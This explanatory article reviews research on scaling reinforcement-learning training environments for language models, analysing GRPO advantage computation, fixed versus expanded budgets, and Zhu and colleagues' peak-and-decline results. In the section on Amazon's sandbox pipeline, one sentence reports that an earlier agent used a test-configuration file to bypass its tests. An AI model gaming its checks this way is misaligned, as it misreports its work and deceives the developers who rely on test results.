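# Diminishing returns in reinforcement-learning scaling: why performance can peak and then decline as training environments multiply

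## How language models are trained in environments, and what it means to add more

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a longer phase in which the model learns to predict text. They began with mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI. Developers have since turned to agents, models that take many actions in a row, such as running commands, searching documents or clicking through a website. The setting in which an agent acts is its environment, and all the environments in one training run make up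 the environment pool.

Pools of training environments have become large. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes training a model in more than 10,000 environments from over 20 domains. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek introduced no new algorithm for this stage of training and credited essentially all the gains to the scale, diversity and verifiability of its data and environments. That explanation does not separate the effects of the three properties, so it does not show how much the number of environments contributed.

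Adding training environments can make a model perform worse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, trained a model on increasingly large pools of environments and found that its performance fell at some sizes. This is surprising because a model that has practised in many settings should pick up habits that work across them, and so do better in an unfamiliar one. To interpret the result, we need to know what happens in a single training step and exactly what the experimenters increased.

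### One training step

Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions the model can take and the surrounding state that determines their effects. A task pairs an instruction with a grader, which is a test, program or second model that scores the attempt.

A software repair task, for example, usually includes a written issue describing a bug, the code repository containing it, and two kinds of tests (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Master*). Fail-to-pass tests fail on the broken code and should pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated function gets the same reward as no patch.

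*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs such tasks. The training program starts a sandbox, an isolated container that holds the unrepaired repository and its dependencies, and gives the model the issue. The model runs commands and edits files over many turns until it stops, and one complete attempt is called a rollout. The program then extracts the model's changes as a patch, applies it in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. The program leaves test-configuration files out of the patch because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

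The model picks its words partly at random, so repeated attempts at the same task take different courses. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm at Amazon and in much of the research on this subject, relies on those differences. It collects a group of rollouts of one task and gives each rollout an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one rollout passes, its advantage is +3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that a success's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. A lone success therefore carries great weight, even when the model reached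 it by luck. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation, and the version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the mean.

Finally, the training algorithm updates the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. It uses the advantages to compute a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the reward on the task. A step in that direction makes the actions in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely.

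A single update covers many tasks, and they all affect the same parameters, whatever environment they come from. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 32 tasks with five rollouts each in a small stress test of their training system. One code-repair run in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 128 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or 2,048 rollouts per update, with a language model instead of tests as the grader. Such runs typically converged within 40 to 50 updates, or roughly 80,000 to 100,000 rollouts.

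### Why a task counts only when attempts differ

If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, because the model always fails or always succeeds, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The task then adds nothing to the update, even though running it used compute.

If a model solves a task with probability p, the rollouts in a group of G all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G (Koyluoglu, 2026, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*). Otherwise the group is mixed, with both successes and failures. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, all 16 rollouts in a group fail with probability 0.98^16, about 0.72, so the group is mixed about 28% of the time. At a success rate of 30%, the chance of a mixed group is 99.7%.

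| Success rate on the task | Mixed group with 5 rollouts | With 16 rollouts | With 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 2% (or 98%) | 10% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% (or 90%) | 41% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 30% (or 70%) | 83% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

Uniform groups are common. Koyluoglu had a small model answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before training. On 51.4% of them, all eight answers were correct or all eight were wrong. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in software repair, where two stronger models solved most issues either on every attempt or on none.

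The set of useful tasks also changes during training. In the simulations of *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the share of uniform groups rises toward one as the model masters its tasks. Tasks can also go from uniform to mixed, as about 20% of the queries did in a run with search agents that Koyluoglu cites. The method in *DAPO* (2025) keeps updates full by generating rollouts for more tasks than an update needs and discarding the uniform groups, but this wastes the discarded rollouts. Liu and colleagues retire tasks that the model always solves or repeatedly fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees would use a task only if the model succeeded at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

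The stated size of a pool is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular model can learn from it. A thousand new environments in which the model never succeeds use compute but produce no gradient. Environments with a 2% success rate contribute, but a run that visits each task only once will get no gradient from about 72% of them.

### What developers increase when they scale

Barber and Denain found no standard boundary between an environment and a task. A simulated spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one. Song and colleagues' counts for four public collections of software-repair tasks show how much the totals depend on which unit is counted.

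| Collection | Tasks | Container images | Code repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 14,103 | 114 | 114 |
| SWE-rebench | 6,542 | 6,542 | 1,429 |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,578 | 10 |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 2,438 | 11 |

R2E-Gym has forty times as many environments as SWE-smith if each container image counts as an environment, but less than a tenth as many if each repository does.

"Scaling environments" can mean increasing any of at least five quantities. An environment type is a setting with its own tools, state and rules, such as a card game or an airline's booking system. Adding a type exposes the model to new rules. Adding tasks within a type varies the problem under the same rules, which makes memorized answers less useful. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, for instance, 1,827 synthesized environments contain 4,417 tasks, or about 2.4 each. A training sample is one use of a task in an update. The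 same task can supply many samples, so a developer can lengthen a run without building new environments or tasks.

Compute is a further quantity, and it has parts of its own. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure it in rollouts and write it as a product:

C = B × n × M

where B is the number of problems in each update, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of updates. Doubling any factor doubles the bill, but the results differ. More rollouts per problem raise the odds of a mixed group. More updates let the model build on what it has just learned. Counting rollouts also hides large differences in cost, since an agent's rollout can be very long: Liu and colleagues allow up to 100 turns and 131,072 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

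The number of parallel copies is the figure most easily mistaken for variety. Running more copies collects rollouts faster but adds no new rules or problems. Amazon's runs averaged about 26,000 sandboxes each, though each run used only 24 to 88 distinct task images. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 380,000 sandboxes running at once. The LongCat team reports both kinds of figure for one system, with more than 10,000 environments in the pool and up to 32,000 running concurrently.

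Each of these quantities acts through a different mechanism, so a result about one is weak evidence about the others. Cheng and colleagues found that, on a fixed set of easier mathematics problems, going beyond 512 rollouts per problem brought no further improvement, even at 2,048. They regard that limit as expected for a fixed model and a fixed problem set. The experiment added no new environment types, so it is not evidence that adding them stops helping. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) treats environment diversity and compute as separate dimensions. Its finding that more training on code tasks also improved other kinds of task concerns compute, so it does not directly support using a larger pool of environments.

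Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, extend the phrase further, to harder tasks, more realistic settings and richer feedback. They also warn of diminishing returns from merely adding more heterogeneous environments.

### The shapes a curve can take

Most experiments on pool size produce a graph of test score against the number of environment types. In a steady rise, the score increases with each addition to the pool, as in *SCALER* (2026), which went from 8 to 2,739 environments. With diminishing but positive returns, the score keeps rising by smaller amounts. In *Agent-World* (2026), it rose quickly up to 500 environments and more slowly from there to about 2,000. In a plateau, adding environments makes no measurable difference. In a peak and decline, the score is highest at an intermediate pool size and lower for larger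 pools.

The categories don't have sharp boundaries. A straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the pool by ten, becomes a curve with diminishing returns on an ordinary axis. If there are five or six pool sizes and one run at each, an unlucky run can make a plateau look like a decline.

The choice of test matters more. Researchers can evaluate a model on new tasks from the types of environment it trained in, or on held-out types that never appeared in training. Zhu and colleagues did both. Each of their larger pools contained the smaller ones, and they used the first 20 environments as the fixed test of familiar types. As the pool grows, those 20 receive a smaller share of the training, which alone can lower the model's score on them. Over the same range, the held-out score can rise because training in more types of environment prepares a model for unfamiliar rules.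 With long training in a small pool, a model can score very well on familiar types but learn habits that don't work elsewhere. If researchers instead test on whatever the current pool contains, adding hard environments lowers the average score even if the model has become no worse at anything.

The grader can also make training scores misleading. When Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests in their software tasks, the model appeared to master fewer training tasks but did better on separate benchmark problems.

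### Fixed and expanded budgets

Under a fixed budget, every run gets the same total training however many environments it covers. Zhu and colleagues gave each run 7,680 samples. Spread evenly, that is 384 samples per environment with 20 environments, and about 45 with the 170 that remained after they set aside 30 for testing. This budget fixes compute only approximately, because a sample from a game that lasts many turns takes more compute than one that asks a single question about a picture.

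Under an expanded budget, each environment gets the same amount of training, so the total grows with the number of environments. At 384 samples per environment, 170 environments would take 65,280 samples, 8.5 times as many as 20 environments would.

The two designs answer different questions. A fixed budget suits a developer who must decide how widely to spread a given amount of compute. A decline under that design may mean only that the model got too little practice in each environment, and a longer run might remove it. Less practice in each environment can also keep the model on easier tasks. In *SCALER*, tasks within an environment become harder as the model improves, so a fixed budget forces a choice between many environments at modest difficulty and a few at high difficulty.

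If the training budget grows with the number of environments, each environment gets as much practice as before, so a decline in performance is harder to blame on too little practice. More likely causes are interference, where training on one task harms performance on another, faulty graders, or a training process that becomes unstable in long runs. An improvement could come from either the added environments or the additional training. To separate the two, researchers would have to train a model on the smaller pool for as long as on the larger one and compare the results.

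## An experiment in which performance peaked and then fell

Zhu and colleagues trained models under a fixed budget and an expanded one, using the same pool of environments and the same held-out test for both. Under the fixed budget, models trained on the full pool did about as well on unfamiliar environments as models trained on a small random subset. Under the expanded budget, scores rose and then fell steeply. This fall is harder to explain away than the fixed-budget result, though some of the numbers for it are inconsistent with others in the same work.

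### The environments and the model

The pool holds 200 environments that show the model their state as an image. Zhu and colleagues drew on two existing collections, the small VisGym and a much larger one that Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *Gym-V*. Some environments are single-turn, where the model looks at a picture and gives one answer, such as the number of colours needed to colour a drawn graph. Others are multi-turn, where the model acts repeatedly, for example to cross a room without stepping on lava or to play Othello.

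Zhu and colleagues picked the 30 held-out environments at random, 20 single-turn and 10 multi-turn, which left 170 for training. They evaluated each model on 100 newly generated tasks per environment. They scored single-turn tasks by success rate and multi-turn tasks by normalized return, which is the total reward from an episode put on a common scale.

The main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that takes images and text as input. Training used GRPO with 16 rollouts per task, so the fixed budget of 7,680 samples came to about 123,000 rollouts. Before training, the model solved 13.8% of the held-out single-turn tasks and scored 9.5 on the multi-turn ones.

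### The same training, spread over more environments

From the drops at some pool sizes under the fixed budget, Zhu and colleagues concluded that adding environment types can do harm. Their main results allow a more exact comparison, because they include a model trained on all 170 environments and another trained on 30 drawn at random, evenly across categories. A third model trained on 30 environments chosen by a method explained below. They repeated all this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The held-out scores were:

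| Training environments | 4B, single-turn | 4B, multi-turn | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| 30 at random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

On single-turn tasks, the smaller model scored 17.9% after training on 30 random environments and 17.6% after training on all 170. With 2,000 test tasks, each score has a sampling error of about 0.9 points, so the two are practically the same. The multi-turn scores are higher with the larger pool. If each of the 30 held-out environments counts equally, the smaller model averages 14.3 after training on 30 environments and 14.5 after training on 170, and the larger model averages 17.0 and 17.2.

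Performance on unfamiliar environments plateaued. It was no better or worse with the full pool, which gave each environment about 45 samples, than with the random pool, which gave each 256. The lack of improvement is disappointing given the cost of building the other 140 environments.

Training lowered some scores in the table, but the declines don't track the number of training environments. The smaller model's score on unfamiliar multi-turn tasks fell from 9.5 to 7.1 after training on 30 random environments, but fell less after training on all 170.

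Less practice per environment did hurt performance on familiar environments. Zhu and colleagues found that the model trained on the full pool solved 25.4% of single-turn tasks in the 30 selected environments. The model trained only on those 30 had practiced on each more than five times as much, and it solved 37.7%.

Zhu and colleagues summarize results as relative improvements over the untrained model, averaged over single-turn and multi-turn scores. Low baselines inflate these percentages, since one extra point on a score of 9.5 counts as a gain of more than 10%. The selected environments give the smaller model a held-out gain of 40.3%, which corresponds to 7.2 points on one score and 2.7 on the other. The headline average gain of 143.2% for the complete method combines familiar and held-out environments, and the held-out gain alone averages about 71%.

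Training had little effect on performance outside the environments, changing each Qwen model's score by less than two points on three general tests of image understanding.

### More training for more environments

Zhu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a larger budget of 256 samples per environment, so total training grew from 5,120 samples with 20 environments to 40,960 with 160. Success on the 20 reference environments, which are in every pool, peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. Held-out success peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160.

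The drop on the 20 reference environments is the best evidence in the work that a larger pool can hurt performance. Each of these environments got the same 256 samples in every run, yet the model ended up 24 points worse on them. Too little training on them can't explain the drop, which is also far larger than the test's sampling error.

Zhu and colleagues also gave all 170 environments the expanded budget. The selected 30 needed no new run, since 30 times 256 is 7,680.

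| Training | Samples | Selected 30, single-turn | Selected 30, multi-turn | Held-out, single-turn | Held-out, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170, fixed budget | 7,680 | 25.4 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| All 170, expanded budget | 43,520 | 33.1 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 9.8 |
| Selected 30 | 7,680 | 37.7 | 25.4 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Extra training improved the full-pool model on every measure and cut its gap with the selected-environment model on held-out single-turn tasks from 3.4 points to 0.5, so most of that gap came from too little training. The full-pool model still trailed by 2.4 points on held-out multi-turn tasks and by 4.6 points on familiar single-turn tasks, on which both models had now trained equally. The selected-environment model reached its scores with less than a fifth as much training.

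The two sets of expanded-budget results are hard to reconcile. On the curve, held-out success is 23.6% with 160 environments. In the table, with 170, it is 20.5% for single-turn environments and 9.8% for multi-turn ones, or 16.9% overall if each environment counts equally. Ten more environments should not make that much difference, since success on the curve fell only about 1.3 points for every ten added between 60 and 160.

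At its peak, the curve reaches 36.4% with an ordinary pool of 60 environments. This is far above the best method that Zhu and colleagues tried on the same model, which scored 22.1 on single-turn tasks and 16.8 on multi-turn tasks. They describe all their held-out results as coming from the same 30 environments and don't explain the difference. They may have scored the curve differently. Until that is clear, points on the curve can be compared only with one another, and it remains unknown whether 30 selected environments would beat 60 ordinary ones with twice the training.

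Each larger pool also contained all the smaller ones, and the experiment added environments in only one order. The decline could therefore have come from a few problematic environments among the last hundred rather than from the number of environments. Adding them in a different order would test this.

### Unrepeated runs and longer runs

Zhu and colleagues describe no repeated runs, and their tables have no error bars. Reruns with a new random seed can differ by very little or by a lot:

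- In *QLPO* (2026), the average score over five benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.5 to 0.7 points across three GRPO runs.
- Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B to operate simple web pages. One setting seemed to beat the starting model by 5.1 points. Six training runs with that setting then scored between 45.5% and 52.7%, with an average almost exactly at the starting level.
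- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three runs with one fine-tuning recipe scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7.

A fall of 24 points is well outside those ranges. The position of the peak is much less certain, since a rerun could easily move it from 40 environments to 60 or the reverse. Chance variation between seeds could also explain the differences of about three points between some ways of choosing environments.

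Run length is a more serious problem for the expanded budget. The model with 160 environments trained on four times as many samples as the one with 40, and GRPO can damage a model that trains for too long even when the tasks stay the same. *CIGPO* (2026) describes an agent that reads evidence over several turns. Under ordinary GRPO, its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 0.430 after 50 steps but zero by step 200, when every output broke the required format. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports similar collapses in search agents, whose outputs became garbled and then endlessly repetitive.

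Gan and colleagues found a milder decline in the same base model that Zhu and colleagues used. With a fairly high learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, success was 50.9% after an early round of training and later fell to between 35 and 40%. With an even higher rate, it fell to zero. If something like this happened within each of the longer runs, a graph of final scores against pool size would show a peak and a decline that the number of environments did not cause.

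The full-pool model counts against this explanation because it improved when its training grew from 7,680 to 43,520 samples, the longest run of all. It may still have peaked before the end of that run. Researchers could test the explanation by training a model on 40 environments for 40,960 samples, or by evaluating the larger runs at several points during training. Zhu and colleagues report neither test, and they don't give the number of updates in each run.

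### Six environments in text and in images

Zhu and colleagues suspected interference, and they tried to find out whether the images had something to do with it. They built two versions of six environments. One showed each task as an image and the other described it in text, with the rules unchanged. For each version they trained six specialist models, one per environment, and one model on all six together. These are the success rates, in percent:

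| Environment | Text, specialist | Text, mixed | Images, specialist | Images, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition table | 37.5 | 36.1 | 27.8 | 26.1 |
| Small Sudoku | 82.1 | 80.2 | 72.9 | 59.1 |
| Counting rectangles | 61.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 51.5 |
| Rotating a matrix | 92.0 | 93.3 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Spiral matrix | 93.7 | 94.9 | 43.5 | 40.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe questions | 55.8 | 52.6 | 45.1 | 39.3 |
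| Average | 70.4 | 69.5 | 48.4 | 43.2 |

The mixed model's average score was 1.3% lower than the specialists' in text (a little under one point) and 10.7% lower in images (about five points). Sudoku accounts for nearly half the loss in images. On images, the mixed model still scored far higher than the untrained model, which averaged 22.1%, and achieved about 80% of the specialists' improvement.

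Part of the loss may come from the mixed model practising each environment less. Zhu and colleagues state as a general rule that every run used 7,680 samples. If that rule applied here, each specialist practised its environment 7,680 times, while the mixed model saw each one about 1,280 times. This would matter less in the text version, where the untrained model already averaged 46.5% and had less to learn. Training the mixed model on 46,080 samples would have tested interference more cleanly.

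Each specialist was also tested on the five environments it had not trained on. On average, training in one environment raised scores in the others by about 4 points in both the image and text versions. Of the 30 cross-environment changes in each version, 9 were losses in images and 6 in text, but the largest loss was 2.9 points in images and 5.5 in text. These transfer matrices give mixed support to Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that visual environments are more likely to harm one another.

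Some pairs of tasks greatly improved each other's scores. In the image setting, training on matrix rotation raised the spiral-matrix score from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly above the 43.5% reached by the model trained on the spiral task itself. Training on tic-tac-toe questions lowered four of the other five scores, but the drops were small enough to be noise.

In *Gym-V*, transfer between visual environments was also mostly positive. Meng and colleagues trained models on one category of single-turn environments at a time and tested them on held-out environments from six categories. Scores rose in 25 of the 30 cross-category comparisons. Geometry was the worst category to train on, lowering puzzle scores by 3.4 points. The researchers suggest that many geometry tasks reward reading a quantity directly from the picture, an approach that fails on tasks that need several steps.

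Zhu and colleagues measured conflict more directly by comparing gradients. For each environment they drew ten batches of ten tasks, ran 16 rollouts per task and computed the gradient of each batch. They compared environments by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The similarities were more extreme in images than in text, and several were strongly negative. Where the similarity between two environments is strongly negative, an update that helps one would tend to undo progress on the other. The researchers don't report whether the pairs with opposed gradients were the ones that lost points in the transfer tests.

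The model also reads the pictures badly, a simpler problem that probably contributes. Zhu and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts by hand and found that most came from misreading the visual state or misunderstanding how actions change it. Giving the untrained model the key facts of the state in words raised its average single-turn success from 13.5% to 31.7%.

A model that can't locate the pieces will often fail all 16 rollouts, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal. Meng and colleagues saw this effect when training on a longest-path task, where a model given only images made little progress, while one also given captions soon reached nearly the best possible score. Visual environments can therefore lose more when training is spread thinly across many environments, even where their gradients don't conflict.

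### Choosing a smaller pool

If some environments duplicate or conflict with others, a developer may get better results by training on a well-chosen subset. Zhu and colleagues select this subset with a method they call Ability-aware Environment Selection. It starts from what a model does in an environment, since two tasks with different descriptions may require the same skills.

The researchers collected 40 attempts at each environment, half from Qwen3-VL-4B and half from Google's stronger Gemini-3-Flash, so that the set would contain both failures and successes. GPT-5 split each attempt into small units of behaviour, such as locating a target, and merged units that meant the same thing. The researchers then dropped rare units. GPT-5 also separated core abilities, which a task requires, from soft ones, such as formatting an answer. Each environment's resulting profile lists its abilities,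 their frequencies and the order in which they tend to occur. Across all 200 environments, there were 72 core abilities.

The selection starts with an empty set S and adds one environment at a time. Each candidate e gets a score:

Gain(e | S) = NewCoverage(e, S) − Redundancy(e, S) − Conflict(e, S)

NewCoverage is the total weight of the candidate's abilities that no environment in S has yet, and core abilities have larger weights. Redundancy is the similarity between the candidate's profile and the closest profile in S. Conflict is a penalty based on the environment in S whose gradient most opposes the candidate's. If the cosine between the two gradients is −0.3, the penalty is 0.3, and if no environment in S has a negative cosine with the candidate, the penalty is zero.

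Suppose a candidate environment adds two core abilities with a weight of 1 each, has a similarity of 0.6 to its nearest neighbour, and has a worst cosine of −0.3. Its gain is 2 − 0.6 − 0.3, or 1.1. The candidate with the highest gain joins the set, and the process repeats until the set covers every core ability, which took 30 environments.

Zhu and colleagues removed the two penalties one at a time to see which parts of the score mattered. They also tried choosing environments whose descriptions or program code were as different as possible. All the models in this comparison are Qwen3-VL-4B, trained at the fixed budget and tested on held-out environments.

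| Selection | Environments | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Different descriptions | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Different code | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 |
| Full method without redundancy penalty | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 |
| Full method without conflict penalty | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Full method | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Without the conflict penalty, the multi-turn score drops from 12.2 to 6.8, below the untrained model's 9.5. This is some of the most direct evidence here that opposed gradients matter for generalization. But it comes from ten environments and apparently one run, and removing the penalty also changed how many environments were in the set and which ones. The single-turn scores don't show that conflict matters more than the other factor, since removing either penalty lowers them by about the same amount.

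The selected set's advantage carried over to other models. Zhu and colleagues chose the set with gradients from Qwen3-VL-4B, and it also beat the random set on the 8-billion-parameter version and on InternVL3-8B, a model from another family. On InternVL3-8B, the selected set's held-out scores were 18.3 and 11.8, against 13.4 and 8.4 for the random set. Because the result held on three models, a lucky training run is a less likely explanation. The random set could still have been an unlucky draw, because the researchers describe only one way of drawing it and no repeated draws.

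Two features of the method make it look better in this comparison. First, the list of 72 abilities came from all 200 environments, including the 30 held-out ones, so the selection aimed to cover skills that the test would require. Second, measuring gradients for 170 candidates before training, at 1,600 rollouts per environment, takes 272,000 rollouts, more than twice as many as the training run itself. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation but leave it out of the matched budgets. A developer who reuses the selected set many times can spread the computation across those runs, but one who trains only once might do better to use it for a longer run.

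### Starting with easier versions

The last part of the work concerns the order of training, which Zhu and colleagues set with what they call a Hierarchical Difficulty Curriculum. In the first stage, the model gets a full written description of each image, along with the key facts, hints and rules. Within that stage, tasks grow larger as the model succeeds, for example from a small grid to a bigger one. When it does well at the target size, the program removes some of the written help and returns to small tasks. By the fifth and last stage, only the image and the basic task description remain. Each environment moves through the stages at its own pace.

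With the selected 30 environments, the curriculum raised the smaller model's held-out scores from 21.0 to 22.1 on single-turn tasks and from 12.2 to 16.8 on multi-turn ones. Enlarging tasks without the written help gave 21.6 and 14.1, while the help alone gave 21.2 and 15.3. The curriculum therefore helped mostly in multi-turn environments, where one misread image can make every later step go wrong. It helped less with the random 30 environments, where the multi-turn score rose only from 7.1 to 9.0, still below the untrained model's score.

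These gains suggest a limit on how far the results generalize. The results come from models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that read images poorly, and better models may not have the same problem. When Meng and colleagues tested untrained models on *Gym-V*, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.5 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro averaged 73.1. A model that can already read the images would get useful rewards from more environments on its first attempts. Training was also short for such a large pool of environments, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the models may not have been fully trained on some of them.

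They did not try the curriculum on all 170 environments, which might have shown whether the full pool did worse because of conflict or just because of tasks that were too hard at the start. They followed the equal-budget design of *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), but difficulty is one of the main differences between the two studies. *RLVE* used text environments that adjusted their difficulty to the model, and held-out performance kept improving as the number of environments grew to 256.

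## Experiments in which more environments kept helping

Several research groups have found that a model keeps improving as its pool of training environments grows. In the best-controlled experiments, which held the total amount of training fixed, models trained in more environments did better in unfamiliar settings. However, the gains shrink as the pool gets larger, and in some of the other experiments the amount of training data varied with the number of environments, so their results don't separate the two effects.

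### Spreading the same training over more environments

Zeng and colleagues ran the closest counterpart to Zhu and colleagues' fixed-budget experiment. They wrote 400 text environments by hand, with problems such as sorting an array, solving a Sudoku or finding an antiderivative. They set 50 aside for testing and trained each of four models on nested pools of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others, with the same training setup each time. One model had 7 billion parameters and no training in reasoning. The other three had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason step by step. All four scored higher on the held-out environments as the pool grew. A program generates the problems in each environment, so even a pool of one had an endless supply of tasks, but the small pools lacked variety in the rules.

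Each environment began with its easiest problems and added a harder level whenever the model solved at least 90% of those at the current top level. By step 400, the top level ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. When Zeng and colleagues instead drew problems from levels 0 to 20 in all 256 environments, every model did worse, so one difficulty setting evidently doesn't suit a large pool. But they varied the number of environments only with adaptive difficulty, so we don't know whether adding environments would also have kept helping with fixed difficulty.

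The largest run used all 400 environments and started from a small model that had stopped improving on a varied set of about 136,000 problems. About 1,100 GPU-hours of training in the new environments raised the model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Training it on the old problems for another 3,600 GPU-hours instead added only 0.49 points. The two runs differ in much more than the number of environments, but they show that a model that has plateaued on one collection of tasks can still improve by training on others.

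Zeng and colleagues compare their findings to older work on video games. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on procedurally generated levels, first in CoinRun and later in Procgen, and agents trained on more levels did better on new ones. The levels of a game share its rules, so they correspond to tasks rather than environment types.

For language models, adding tasks of one kind can stop helping early. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems. Performance levelled off early on both sets, and the larger one brought little benefit.

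They then compared 20,000 synthetic problems from one environment with 5,000 from each of four. In the first environment, the model writes a program that fits a description and some examples. In the others, it works out which input produced a given output, predicts a program's output, or finds an input that makes a test fail. The model trained in all four did better on mathematics benchmarks, though neither model had practised mathematics. On programming benchmarks, it was slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

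The small loss on single attempts is unsurprising, since the four-environment model had a quarter as many program-writing problems. Part of its advantage may also come from problem difficulty, because the single-environment model became too specialized in easy problems and got worse at medium ones, which didn't happen with four environments. Comparing one environment with four can't show what happens with dozens.

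### A scaling law for environments

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, controlled the amount of training most carefully. In their main setting, a model solves mathematics problems with the help of Python tools. The environments differ in how the tools behave, for example in whether variables survive from one call to the next. Pools ranged from 8 to 256 environments. Every run had 1,000 updates and 256,000 samples, with eight rollouts per sample, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds. They fitted the results to a power law:

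L = L∞ + K × D^(−α)

Here L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, so a lower L is better. D is the number of environments, K is a constant, and L∞ is the limit of L as D increases. The exponent α sets how quickly L approaches L∞.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the exponent α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts per task. A tenfold increase in environments therefore removes about 61% of the loss that more environments could remove. The corresponding figures are 45% for tasks and 22% for rollouts. The exponents ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain that He and colleagues tried.

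They also tested what makes an environment count as new. Changing only the content, such as the random seed that generates the problems, gave an exponent of just 0.07. In software repair, they compared two pools of 64 environments with equal training. The model trained on 64 variants of a single code repository solved 18.0% of tasks in unfamiliar repositories, while the model trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%.

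An earlier calibration run shows the returns shrinking on an ordinary scale of success rates:

| Environments | Success on held-out mathematics problems | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.1% | |
| 128 | 30.4% | 2.3 points |
| 256 | 31.2% | 0.8 points |
| 512 | 31.5% | 0.3 points |

These scores flatten much faster than the fitted law implies. With an exponent of 0.41, a gain of 2.3 points from the first doubling should be followed by gains of about 1.9 and 1.5 points from the next two. Noise could explain some of the difference, and so could a shortage of distinct environments. He and colleagues' generator could produce only 384 distinct structures in this domain, too few for a pool of 512. They defend the ranking of the exponents but not their exact values, and the calibration run is a good reason not to extrapolate from the law.

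### Agents that use software tools

The remaining sweeps concern agents that carry out requests by calling software tools, for example to change a flight booking. The researchers generate the environments automatically. Most of the researchers use supervised fine-tuning before or instead of reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded attempts, often made by a stronger model.

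*Agent-World*, from Renmin University of China and the ByteDance Seed laboratory, has the largest of these pools. The paper compares training on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments, using four parts of three tool-use benchmarks. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 environments. Half of the total improvement came from a web-search test, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. The score on a database test rose from 4.8% to 19.9%.

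The score at zero environments is a misleading start to the curve because it equals the average for Qwen3-8B before any of this training. The change from 0 to 10 environments therefore combines the effect of training itself with any effect of adding environments. In the full recipe, the model first learned to imitate 40,000 attempts by a ByteDance model, then trained with reinforcement learning on 5,000 samples. Only the later points compare one pool size with another, and it is unclear whether the smaller pools also had fewer examples.

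In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 environments made an agent much worse, probably because it overfitted to them. The agent improved substantially with 100 environments and further with 526.

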